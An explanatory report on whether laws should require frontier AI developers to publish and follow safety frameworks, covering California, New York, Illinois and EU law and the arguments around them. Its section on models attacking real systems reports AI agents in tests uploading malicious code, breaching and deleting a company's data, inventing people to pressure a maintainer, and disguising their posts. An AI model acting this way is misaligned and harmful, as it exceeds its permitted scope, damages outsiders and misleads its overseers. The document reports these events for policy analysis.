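# Should safety frameworks for frontier AI be required by law?

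## What a safety framework for frontier AI is, and where the law stands

A safety framework for frontier AI is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI systems explains how it tests them for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds one. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws requiring some version of the practice. Opinions on whether the law should require it range from the view that companies would manage the risks anyway to the view that a duty to write and follow a plan is absurdly inadequate to the danger.

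### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, explain a virology paper and plan a holiday, whereas a narrower system does one kind of task, such as reading X-rays or filtering spam. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models.

Lawmakers treat these models separately from other AI mainly because new dangerous abilities, such as helping someone culture a virus, tend to appear in them first. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) quote this line to explain the scope of their international review of the science. A more practical reason is that very few firms can afford to train such models, so a law can cover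 nearly all of those firms without regulating the thousands of smaller companies that build on AI.

Most laws set their threshold by the amount of computation used to train a model. The US state laws put it at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, which is useful in a legal test, but the figure is only a proxy for what the model can do. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, so *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act says the threshold should change over time. The California Department of Technology must review its state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and asked for public comments on them in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

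Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which models exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) were above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS infers that California's law would in practice cover only those three models' developers, xAI and OpenAI. That inference looks doubtful, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a compliance document under the same law and is unlikely to have done so if it thought itself exempt. The statute also counts computation that a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which outsiders find hard to estimate.

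The state laws aim at catastrophic risk, and they define it narrowly. Under the California statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

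- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count. Biased hiring tools, lost jobs and most deepfakes don't count either, and are the subject of other laws and debates.

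### An example: help with biological weapons

Most company safety frameworks developed around a promise that if a model is found to be capable of a specified dangerous task, the developer will put stronger protections in place before releasing it. The level of ability that triggers these protections is called a capability threshold.

Biological weapons are the best example because in this area companies have had to act on the promise. Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. To test for that ability, specialists ask the model difficult laboratory questions. Developers also run trials in which one group of novices plans the steps towards a weapon with the model's help and another group has only the internet. If the first group does much better, the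 model may have reached the threshold.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model in two situations, depending on the test results. It could do so if the model was far enough below the threshold for the company's ordinary protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), to be adequate. It could also do so if the model was past the threshold, provided that Anthropic had put its tougher ASL-3 protections in place and had checked that the model did not need anything stronger. ASL-3 meant tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and better filters against dangerous requests. If a model needed ASL-3 protections and Anthropic could not supply them at once, the company undertook to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", and Anthropic itself would judge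 what was acceptable.

According to Anthropic's version history, the company added a higher threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Models that reached it would need more than ASL-3 protections.

Three companies faced the condition in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released new models with stronger security, tighter controls on use and real-time monitoring, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The companies had not established that the models would give such help, but they acted as if they had, which is about the most cautious way to apply an if-then rule.

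The company makes these decisions itself and doesn't need any government official's approval. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and an internal official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic has since reorganised the policy around regular risk reports, and the current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the new approval rules in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects board members, must approve a report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on a "marginal risk" assessment, an estimate of how much the model adds to existing dangers. An outside party reviews the report if the company has redacted a significant part of it and the model is "highly capable",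 which GovAI calls a very high bar.

### From company policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, around a summit in Seoul, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such documents. CSIS counts 20 signatories. Outside graders have given most of the leading ones poor marks for keeping their promises. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had a safety framework, and Bengio and colleagues report that the number more than doubled over that year.

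People use "framework" both for these documents and for the laws that may require them. A company safety framework is the document a developer writes. A statutory framework is the set of duties that a law places on frontier developers, which may include writing a company safety framework and following it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company regards as best practice, even where that differs from the law. The company wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's law. It announced the framework shortly before the law took effect and said that much of the content came from practices it had followed for years.

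California lets companies decide most of what their safety frameworks contain. The statute requires the largest developers to describe how they set capability thresholds, how they test against them and what protections they apply, and then to follow what they wrote. It does not specify where to set a threshold or which test to run. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework while it is in force, but it can loosen the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

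### The law in December 2026

California was the first US state to act. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers with less revenue must produce a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

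New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to revise it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the revision as an alignment with California. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue and more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives New York's older thresholds of 100 people for catastrophic risk and $100 million in computing costs.

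Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It has the same thresholds and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework and start hiring an independent auditor every year. No other state requires such an audit. Of the three state laws, only California's is binding so far.

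The European Union's AI Act is broader. It places special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, falls into this category. Under Article 51, the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The Act covers harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

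These European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers, which it lists in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, include fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and requests to withdraw or recall a model. Most of the relevant providers have signed a Code of Practice that gives specific measures for meeting the Act's broad requirements, including a company safety framework. The EU's separate plan to postpone its rules for "high-risk" AI systems did not directly affect the Commission's enforcement powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while that plan was still under negotiation.

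The United States has no federal statute on safety frameworks for frontier AI. Bills are pending in Congress, and the Trump administration favours a light national law that would preempt (override) the states' own laws. Federal safety testing before release is voluntary. CSIS reports that five companies (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) have agreed to let a government centre assess their models.

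Much of this legislation requires what the leading companies were already doing. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53, adding that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. More demanding proposals have fared badly. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

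Anthropic backed SB 53, arguing that the law would stop companies from quietly dropping their commitments when competition got harder. Because the law requires little beyond the companies' existing plans, people who trust the companies can conclude that it is redundant, while those more frightened of the technology can ask why it doesn't require more to address a risk of mass death.

The question of whether frontier developers should have legal duties at all, such as a duty to report serious incidents, comes before the question of which bill is best. The length of the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, is part of the second question.

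## What it means to say that some framework is needed, whatever its form

On 21 August 2024, when California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The company was much surer that there should be a law of this general kind. It said it was "critical to have some framework for managing frontier AI systems", as long as the framework made safety practices public, gave companies a reason to make them work and kept needless burdens to a minimum.

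Anthropic liked that SB 1047 would make every covered developer adopt a safety plan and be honest about it. Some companies still had no plan, and Anthropic saw nothing to stop the others from misleading the public about their test results. It disliked the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm had happened, and it worried that badly run audits would miss the bill's main purpose. A month earlier, before lawmakers adopted many of its amendments, Anthropic (2024) had told an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill. Its view of the bill changed as the text changed, but it thought throughout that the law should require safety plans.

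After Newsom vetoed the bill, Anthropic's October 2024 post *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It said that many approaches could work and that Anthropic was "not wedded to any one in particular". The company preferred a federal law but would accept state laws as a backstop.

Anthropic already had a safety plan, so a law requiring one would cost it less than it would cost a rival without one. But a year earlier, 24 authors from outside the company, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, had reached a similar view in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that governments would have to set standards and make companies comply. It discussed options from voluntary certification to government licences without settling on one, and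 concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". It also warned that hasty rules could become fixed in place, strengthen the biggest companies or give governments a power they might abuse.

### The minimal claim and the strong claim

"Some framework is needed, whatever its form" can mean that at least one statutory framework that could realistically be enacted is better than none (the minimal claim), or that any statutory framework is better than none (the strong claim).

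The strong claim is false, because a law that forced developers to publish every detail of their security would be a statutory framework and would mostly help people who wanted to steal the models. The minimal claim can still be true, as this table illustrates with invented numbers.

| Law | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit over no law | Could it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
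| Developers must publish a safety plan and follow it | 6 | 2 | +4 | Yes |
| Detailed technical rules that soon go out of date | 3 | 8 | −5 | Yes |
| Safety plans checked by an expert federal agency | 12 | 4 | +8 | Not yet |

The minimal claim is true because of the safety-plan law, but the technical rules are a counterexample to the strong claim. The table also shows why someone might accept the minimal claim and still campaign against a law. If the legislature is equally likely to pass either of the two laws that could pass, the average result is −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing, so a person with no influence over the details would be right to prefer no law. Anthropic, whose letters led legislators to rewrite a bill, had reason to be more optimistic.

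People who agree that a law is needed can still disagree about a particular bill, as many did over SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training began, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Early drafts also created a new regulator and required developers to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause a disaster. In August Wiener dropped the regulator and weakened the required standard to "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

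Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. That is very close to the minimal claim that some framework is needed. He objected to this bill because he thought it picked out models by their size and could give the public a false sense of security.

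Business groups conceded less. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted that government had an "appropriate role" in regulating AI, but it called the bill premature and asked for a veto. The Chamber had not conceded the minimal claim, because one can believe that government should regulate AI in some way without believing that frontier developers need special safety duties.

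### "Something must be done"

The British sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister* made a fallacy famous in 1988: something must be done; this is something; therefore this must be done. The conclusion doesn't follow, because many other actions also count as "something", and some of them are worse than doing nothing.

Anyone who goes straight from the minimal claim to support for a bill commits this fallacy. Making the minimal claim alone is not fallacious, because it doesn't involve recommending a particular bill. Anthropic avoided the fallacy by examining SB 1047's provisions before giving a verdict. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) has a title that sounds like the first line of the fallacy, but it argues that Congress should not pass the bill in question as drafted.

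Replacing "this is something" with "this is better than doing nothing, and nothing better is available" makes the conclusion follow. But the new premise is hard to establish, and most of the serious argument over frontier AI bills is about whether it is true.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the minimal claim goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI poses a catastrophic risk that is serious enough, and near enough, to act on now.
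2. Without legal pressure, developers will not manage that risk adequately.
3. Existing law does not fill the gap.
4. A legal duty to manage the risk would reduce it.
5. At least one version of that duty could realistically pass and would cost less than the harm it prevented.

Someone who accepts that AI can do harm could still reject premise 1, but they would have to think that disasters on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are very unlikely, or that there will be enough warning to legislate later.

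Rejecting premise 2 means trusting every frontier developer, even the least careful, to manage these risks responsibly, including when a competitor is about to overtake it. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, wrote in its July letter that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage them.

Anyone who rejects premise 3 has to believe that lawsuits, criminal law and other existing government powers would deter carelessness well enough. Even some opponents of new legislation would find that hard to defend. Kevin Frazier (2025) criticized New York's bill in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, but conceded that people harmed by AI would often struggle to win in court, because they would have to prove that the harm was foreseeable, that the AI caused it, and that the developer had fallen below a standard of care nobody has yet defined.

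Two very different groups reject premise 4. One expects companies to produce paperwork and carry on as before. The other thinks nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe, so even a company that sincerely followed its plan would achieve little. People in the second group usually want a much stricter law, so they may accept the minimal claim while thinking this argument for it is bad.

Premise 5 is the hardest to refute by criticising a bill, because it is true if even one workable version exists. An opponent has to show that every law with a realistic chance of passing would do more harm than good. They might argue, for example, that legislatures reliably spoil good drafts or that any duty would entrench the largest companies.

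The premises are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster that remains after everything companies and existing law already do, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the fraction of the risk that a new law would remove, and *C* the law's total cost. The law is worth having if

*p × L × r > C*.

Suppose there is a 1% chance over ten years of a disaster costing $100 billion, and a law would remove a twentieth of that risk. The law is then worth up to $50 million over the decade, or $5 million a year. If the chance is 0.01%, the same law is worth up to $50,000 a year, which is less than the salary of many compliance officers. Two people can agree about what a law would do but disagree about whether to pass it, because one thinks a disaster is a hundred times more likely.

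### Better than what?

People who say that some framework is needed, whatever its form, are comparing a law with no law, but the realistic alternative might instead be the state laws that already exist or a better law that may never pass. In 2024 and 2025, a dispute among American legal writers was largely about which comparison to make.

Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, objected to SB 1047 mainly because a state was proposing it. They doubted that California could recruit the experts it would need, and they thought it unfair for one state to decide how much risk the whole country should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. They wanted Congress to block such laws before they spread, rather than wait to see whether they caused trouble, because companies make AI investments years in advance and a later federal law could not undo any delay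 the state laws had caused.

Frazier made a more detailed case against the RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025, when it was stricter than the version New York finally adopted. The June bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or huge damage, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Frazier argued that such fines would be trivial for the largest companies but could ruin smaller ones. He also worried that an understaffed attorney general might pursue easier targets, and that judges with little technical training might set precedents based on a poor interpretation of "reasonable". Frazier supported the aim of preventing catastrophes but thought the bill risked "doing more harm than good" and wanted a federal approach instead.

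Peter Salib replied to all three in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many …* (2025), a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute. Salib mainly objected that their criticisms would count against almost any law, since every law contains some vague terms, every regulator is short of resources, and any fixed fine hurts a small firm more than a large one. Salib argued that rejecting RAISE in favour of a better law made sense only if the critics could describe that law and had reason to expect Congress to pass it. Salib saw little sign of either, and thought the likely alternative to RAISE was no law at all, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules.

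Salib is right that an imperfect bill should be compared with what would happen without it. By the table's values, turning down the +4 law to hold out for the +8 law makes sense only if the chance of getting the better one is more than half. This calculation leaves out any harm done during the wait and assumes that passing the first law would rule out the second. But an objection can apply to every law and still be correct. If state attorneys general really can't enforce technical rules, that is a reason to oppose all such state laws, and it is a problem only for someone who also says that a state should pass one.

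Salib also overstated how much Ball and Rozenshtein had conceded. They wrote that laws like SB 1047 were "a good bet" for anyone convinced that the near-term danger was substantial and that preventing it was worth delaying useful AI. They were more optimistic themselves and suspected that Congress had deliberately left the matter alone. Their opposition was consistent with their view of premise 1.

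After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up an expert working group, which, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, reported in June 2025. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, so rejecting one bill did lead to another fairly quickly. The new law was much lighter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what was dropped, including the shutdown requirement and the annual audits. The maximum penalty fell from 30% of a model's computing cost to $1 million per violation. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, written by a libertarian, calls this a better first step than SB 1047, while Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes the bill as "watered-down". Whether the wait was worthwhile depends largely on whether one wanted the audits.

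Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of RAISE with SB 53's wording, as Issie Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into …*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, contrasted the outcome with the patchwork of state laws some people fear. Salib had predicted that states would copy one another rather than write incompatible laws. So far they mostly have, though New York did the copying and the stricter bill Salib defended never took effect. Frazier and Adam Thierer had warned in Lawfare that developers would end up hiring different auditors for different states. Only Illinois has required annual audits so far, but three states are a small sample, and others may still pass different laws.

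Now that states have acted, Congress has to weigh what a federal framework would add against the state laws it would displace. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have created federal safety duties and blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of the state laws it would displace, including future ones. If there were no state laws to displace, now or later, that objection would disappear. The sponsors introduced a revised version in July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, which still overrode state safeguards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*. By December, a further revision left stronger state laws in place, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Members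 of Congress can therefore judge that version largely by what it would add.

A government may intervene even without a statute. Bullock notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, and officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes.

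## Whether the danger is clear enough to legislate now

The case for a law rests first on the premise that the danger is serious and near. In October 2024 there was little public evidence for this. Even Anthropic, while urging governments to hurry, conceded that the help a frontier model gave with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was "still relatively small" compared with what existing software and the internet offered.

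By December 2026, the evidence on cyberattacks had become much stronger. The evidence on biological weapons and loss of control had also grown, but it was less conclusive.

### A test on a simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether frontier models can break into simulated computer networks without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do the same, according to The Decoder.

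AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. A security firm helped build it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and nobody planted a weakness for the models to find. The models' only objective was to take administrative control of the research systems.

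On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed of the Zero Energy cyber range. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

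AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off, so the result does not show what the public could do with the released versions. Zorz (2026) lists other limits in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

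The lack of a security team probably matters most, because defenders would have a long time to notice a 15-hour intrusion. The missing safeguards matter less than they seem to, since a thief who stole the model's weights could also run the model without safeguards. The test may also understate the danger in some ways. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

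An earlier test by an outside security company, Irregular, was less alarming. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws and could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened. The two organisations may define the word differently, or the models may have done better with AISI's tools and budget.

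A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra at that level when it launched the model in November, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

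None of this amounts to a catastrophe as the state laws define it. But people have caused cyber disasters well above the laws' $1 billion threshold without AI. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, at about $10 billion. Such attacks are rare partly because they require skilled labour, and AISI has shown that a model can do a lot of that labour for $168. How often attackers would use that ability to cause a billion-dollar loss depends on their motives and on real organisations' defences, and tests on a simulated network can't measure either.

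### Models that attacked real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic and AISI each found that models under test had attacked people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth later. In each, a model doing a hacking exercise had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

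Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later withdrew that reading. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, adding clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped its attack after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real, but in most of the re-runs it kept going. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates would apply in the real world.

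AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise that AISI gave to seven models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

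The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had left the internet open and disabled the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI accepts that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and that faulty instructions in some runs implied the exercise could not be solved within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The behaviour is also easier to call unsurprising in hindsight. Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated that misconduct would be this severe, and AISI had not expected it either.

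The damage was tiny by the standard of the state laws. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. AISI's worst agent, however, edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which needed a closer look for signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious, so these events appear to be rare. Nobody can yet estimate how often they would occur outside tests, where the safeguards are on but far more people are using the models.

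The most useful lesson for legislators is probably that a law that applied only when a company released a model would have missed these attacks. They came from inside testing systems, and some of the models were not yet on sale.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 is the broadest review of the other two dangers, but it covers only evidence published before December 2025.

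Bengio and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. They also describe a trial in which people using models without safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet at tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models.

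These stand-in tasks fall well short of making an actual weapon. A would-be attacker still has to get equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some experts think these barriers would defeat most novices. Researchers can't easily test this, because a realistic experiment might break the law or the treaties that ban such weapons. Requiring direct proof that AI enables biological attacks before passing a law may therefore mean waiting until an attack happens.

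Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only with extreme effort or loss. Bengio and colleagues write that this would require sufficient ability, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. They judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the ability, partly because AI agents kept failing at long tasks.

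That part of their reasoning is out of date. The models in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch, and the Astra models' successful runs lasted about as long or longer. The summer's events also included small examples of the harmful tendency and of the opportunity, but they were far from a loss of control. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, and no agent tried to break out of the environment AISI had confined it to. Experts still disagree about whether a disaster of this kind is plausible, and the events of 2026 do little to settle the question.

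### The case for waiting

The best-known proposal for delay comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to block certain new federal, state and local AI rules for a limited time. The pause would give new products room to develop, especially those of small firms and open-source projects, and let policymakers find out which problems were real before writing rules about them. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety would still apply.

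Thierer's main evidence is the internet, where Congress chose in the 1990s not to solve every hypothetical problem in advance. By 2022 the digital economy made up about a tenth of US output. Thierer also cites two precedents for a formal pause: a 1998 law that stopped states from singling out the internet for taxes, and a 2004 law that limited safety rules for commercial human spaceflight.

The precedents are weaker than they look. The spaceflight pause applied to rules protecting passengers, who had accepted the danger. Regulators kept licensing launches to protect people on the ground, who had not. Victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic are more like the people on the ground. Both pauses also proved hard to end. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight pause is due to last until 2028. Thierer proposed a time limit for an AI pause too, but no test for when legislators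 had learned enough.

A year later, after the evidence had changed, Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute still defended light-touch regulation. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he accepted that models such as Claude Mythos could help an amateur launch a large cyberattack. But he argued that models will keep improving, and that a government that tightens its rules after each improvement will end up with very heavy rules and no consistent policy. He added that nobody in the 1990s foresaw what people would do with the internet, and that most frontier companies had already agreed to let a federal centre test their models. He was arguing against licensing, which some officials wanted to copy from drug regulation, and his argument has much less force against a duty to publish a safety plan.

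Both arguments rest on Friedrich Hayek's claim in 1945 that no central planner can gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it is practical and hard to write down. A regulator of frontier AI faces an acute version of this problem. The people who know what a model can do, which tests work and which precautions waste time are mostly company employees, and what they know changes every few months.

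Some of the best evidence that safety requirements are hard to specify in advance comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who supports regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary policy. When the company sets requirements for future models, it is likely to spend 95% of its effort on ones that hardly matter and to miss some of the biggest dangers. Such mistakes would be much harder to correct in a statute than in a company's own policy.

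Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will take decades to change the world, about as long as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think this leaves time to adapt. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse through safeguards in the model itself. A model drafting a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so the better defences are outside the model, such as email filters and patched software. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient rather than base policy on one forecast.

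The slow pace of AI adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden economic upheaval. It is a weaker reason to doubt predictions of cyberattacks, because attackers can use AI against a hospital or bank that hasn't adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Bengio and colleagues thought it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

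### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new, society could easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have planned for cars, but nobody could foresee the traffic, and by 1960 suburbs had already been built around driving.

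Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of Collingridge's dilemma the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. The dilemma supports waiting as much as acting early, though people often cite Collingridge in support of early action. His own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and to look for mistakes early. A duty to disclose fits that advice much better than a detailed technical code, because disclosure reveals mistakes and a legislature can repeal the duty without dismantling much.

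### Replies to the case for waiting

Laws take a long time to pass and take effect. In California, 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the state's first legal duties on frontier developers, which came under a different bill. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules for the most capable models until August 2026. A government that starts work only once the danger is clear will therefore have no law in force for some years.

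Models improve much faster than that. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate it would grow about thirtyfold in 23 months. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes a similar complaint from the report's chair, that models' ability to help hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them.

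There is also less time to act after an ability first appears. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to five months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. This strengthens the case for setting up a warning system early. But there is also reason to expect less from a law on American developers, since both of the open-weight models that AISI compared, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese.

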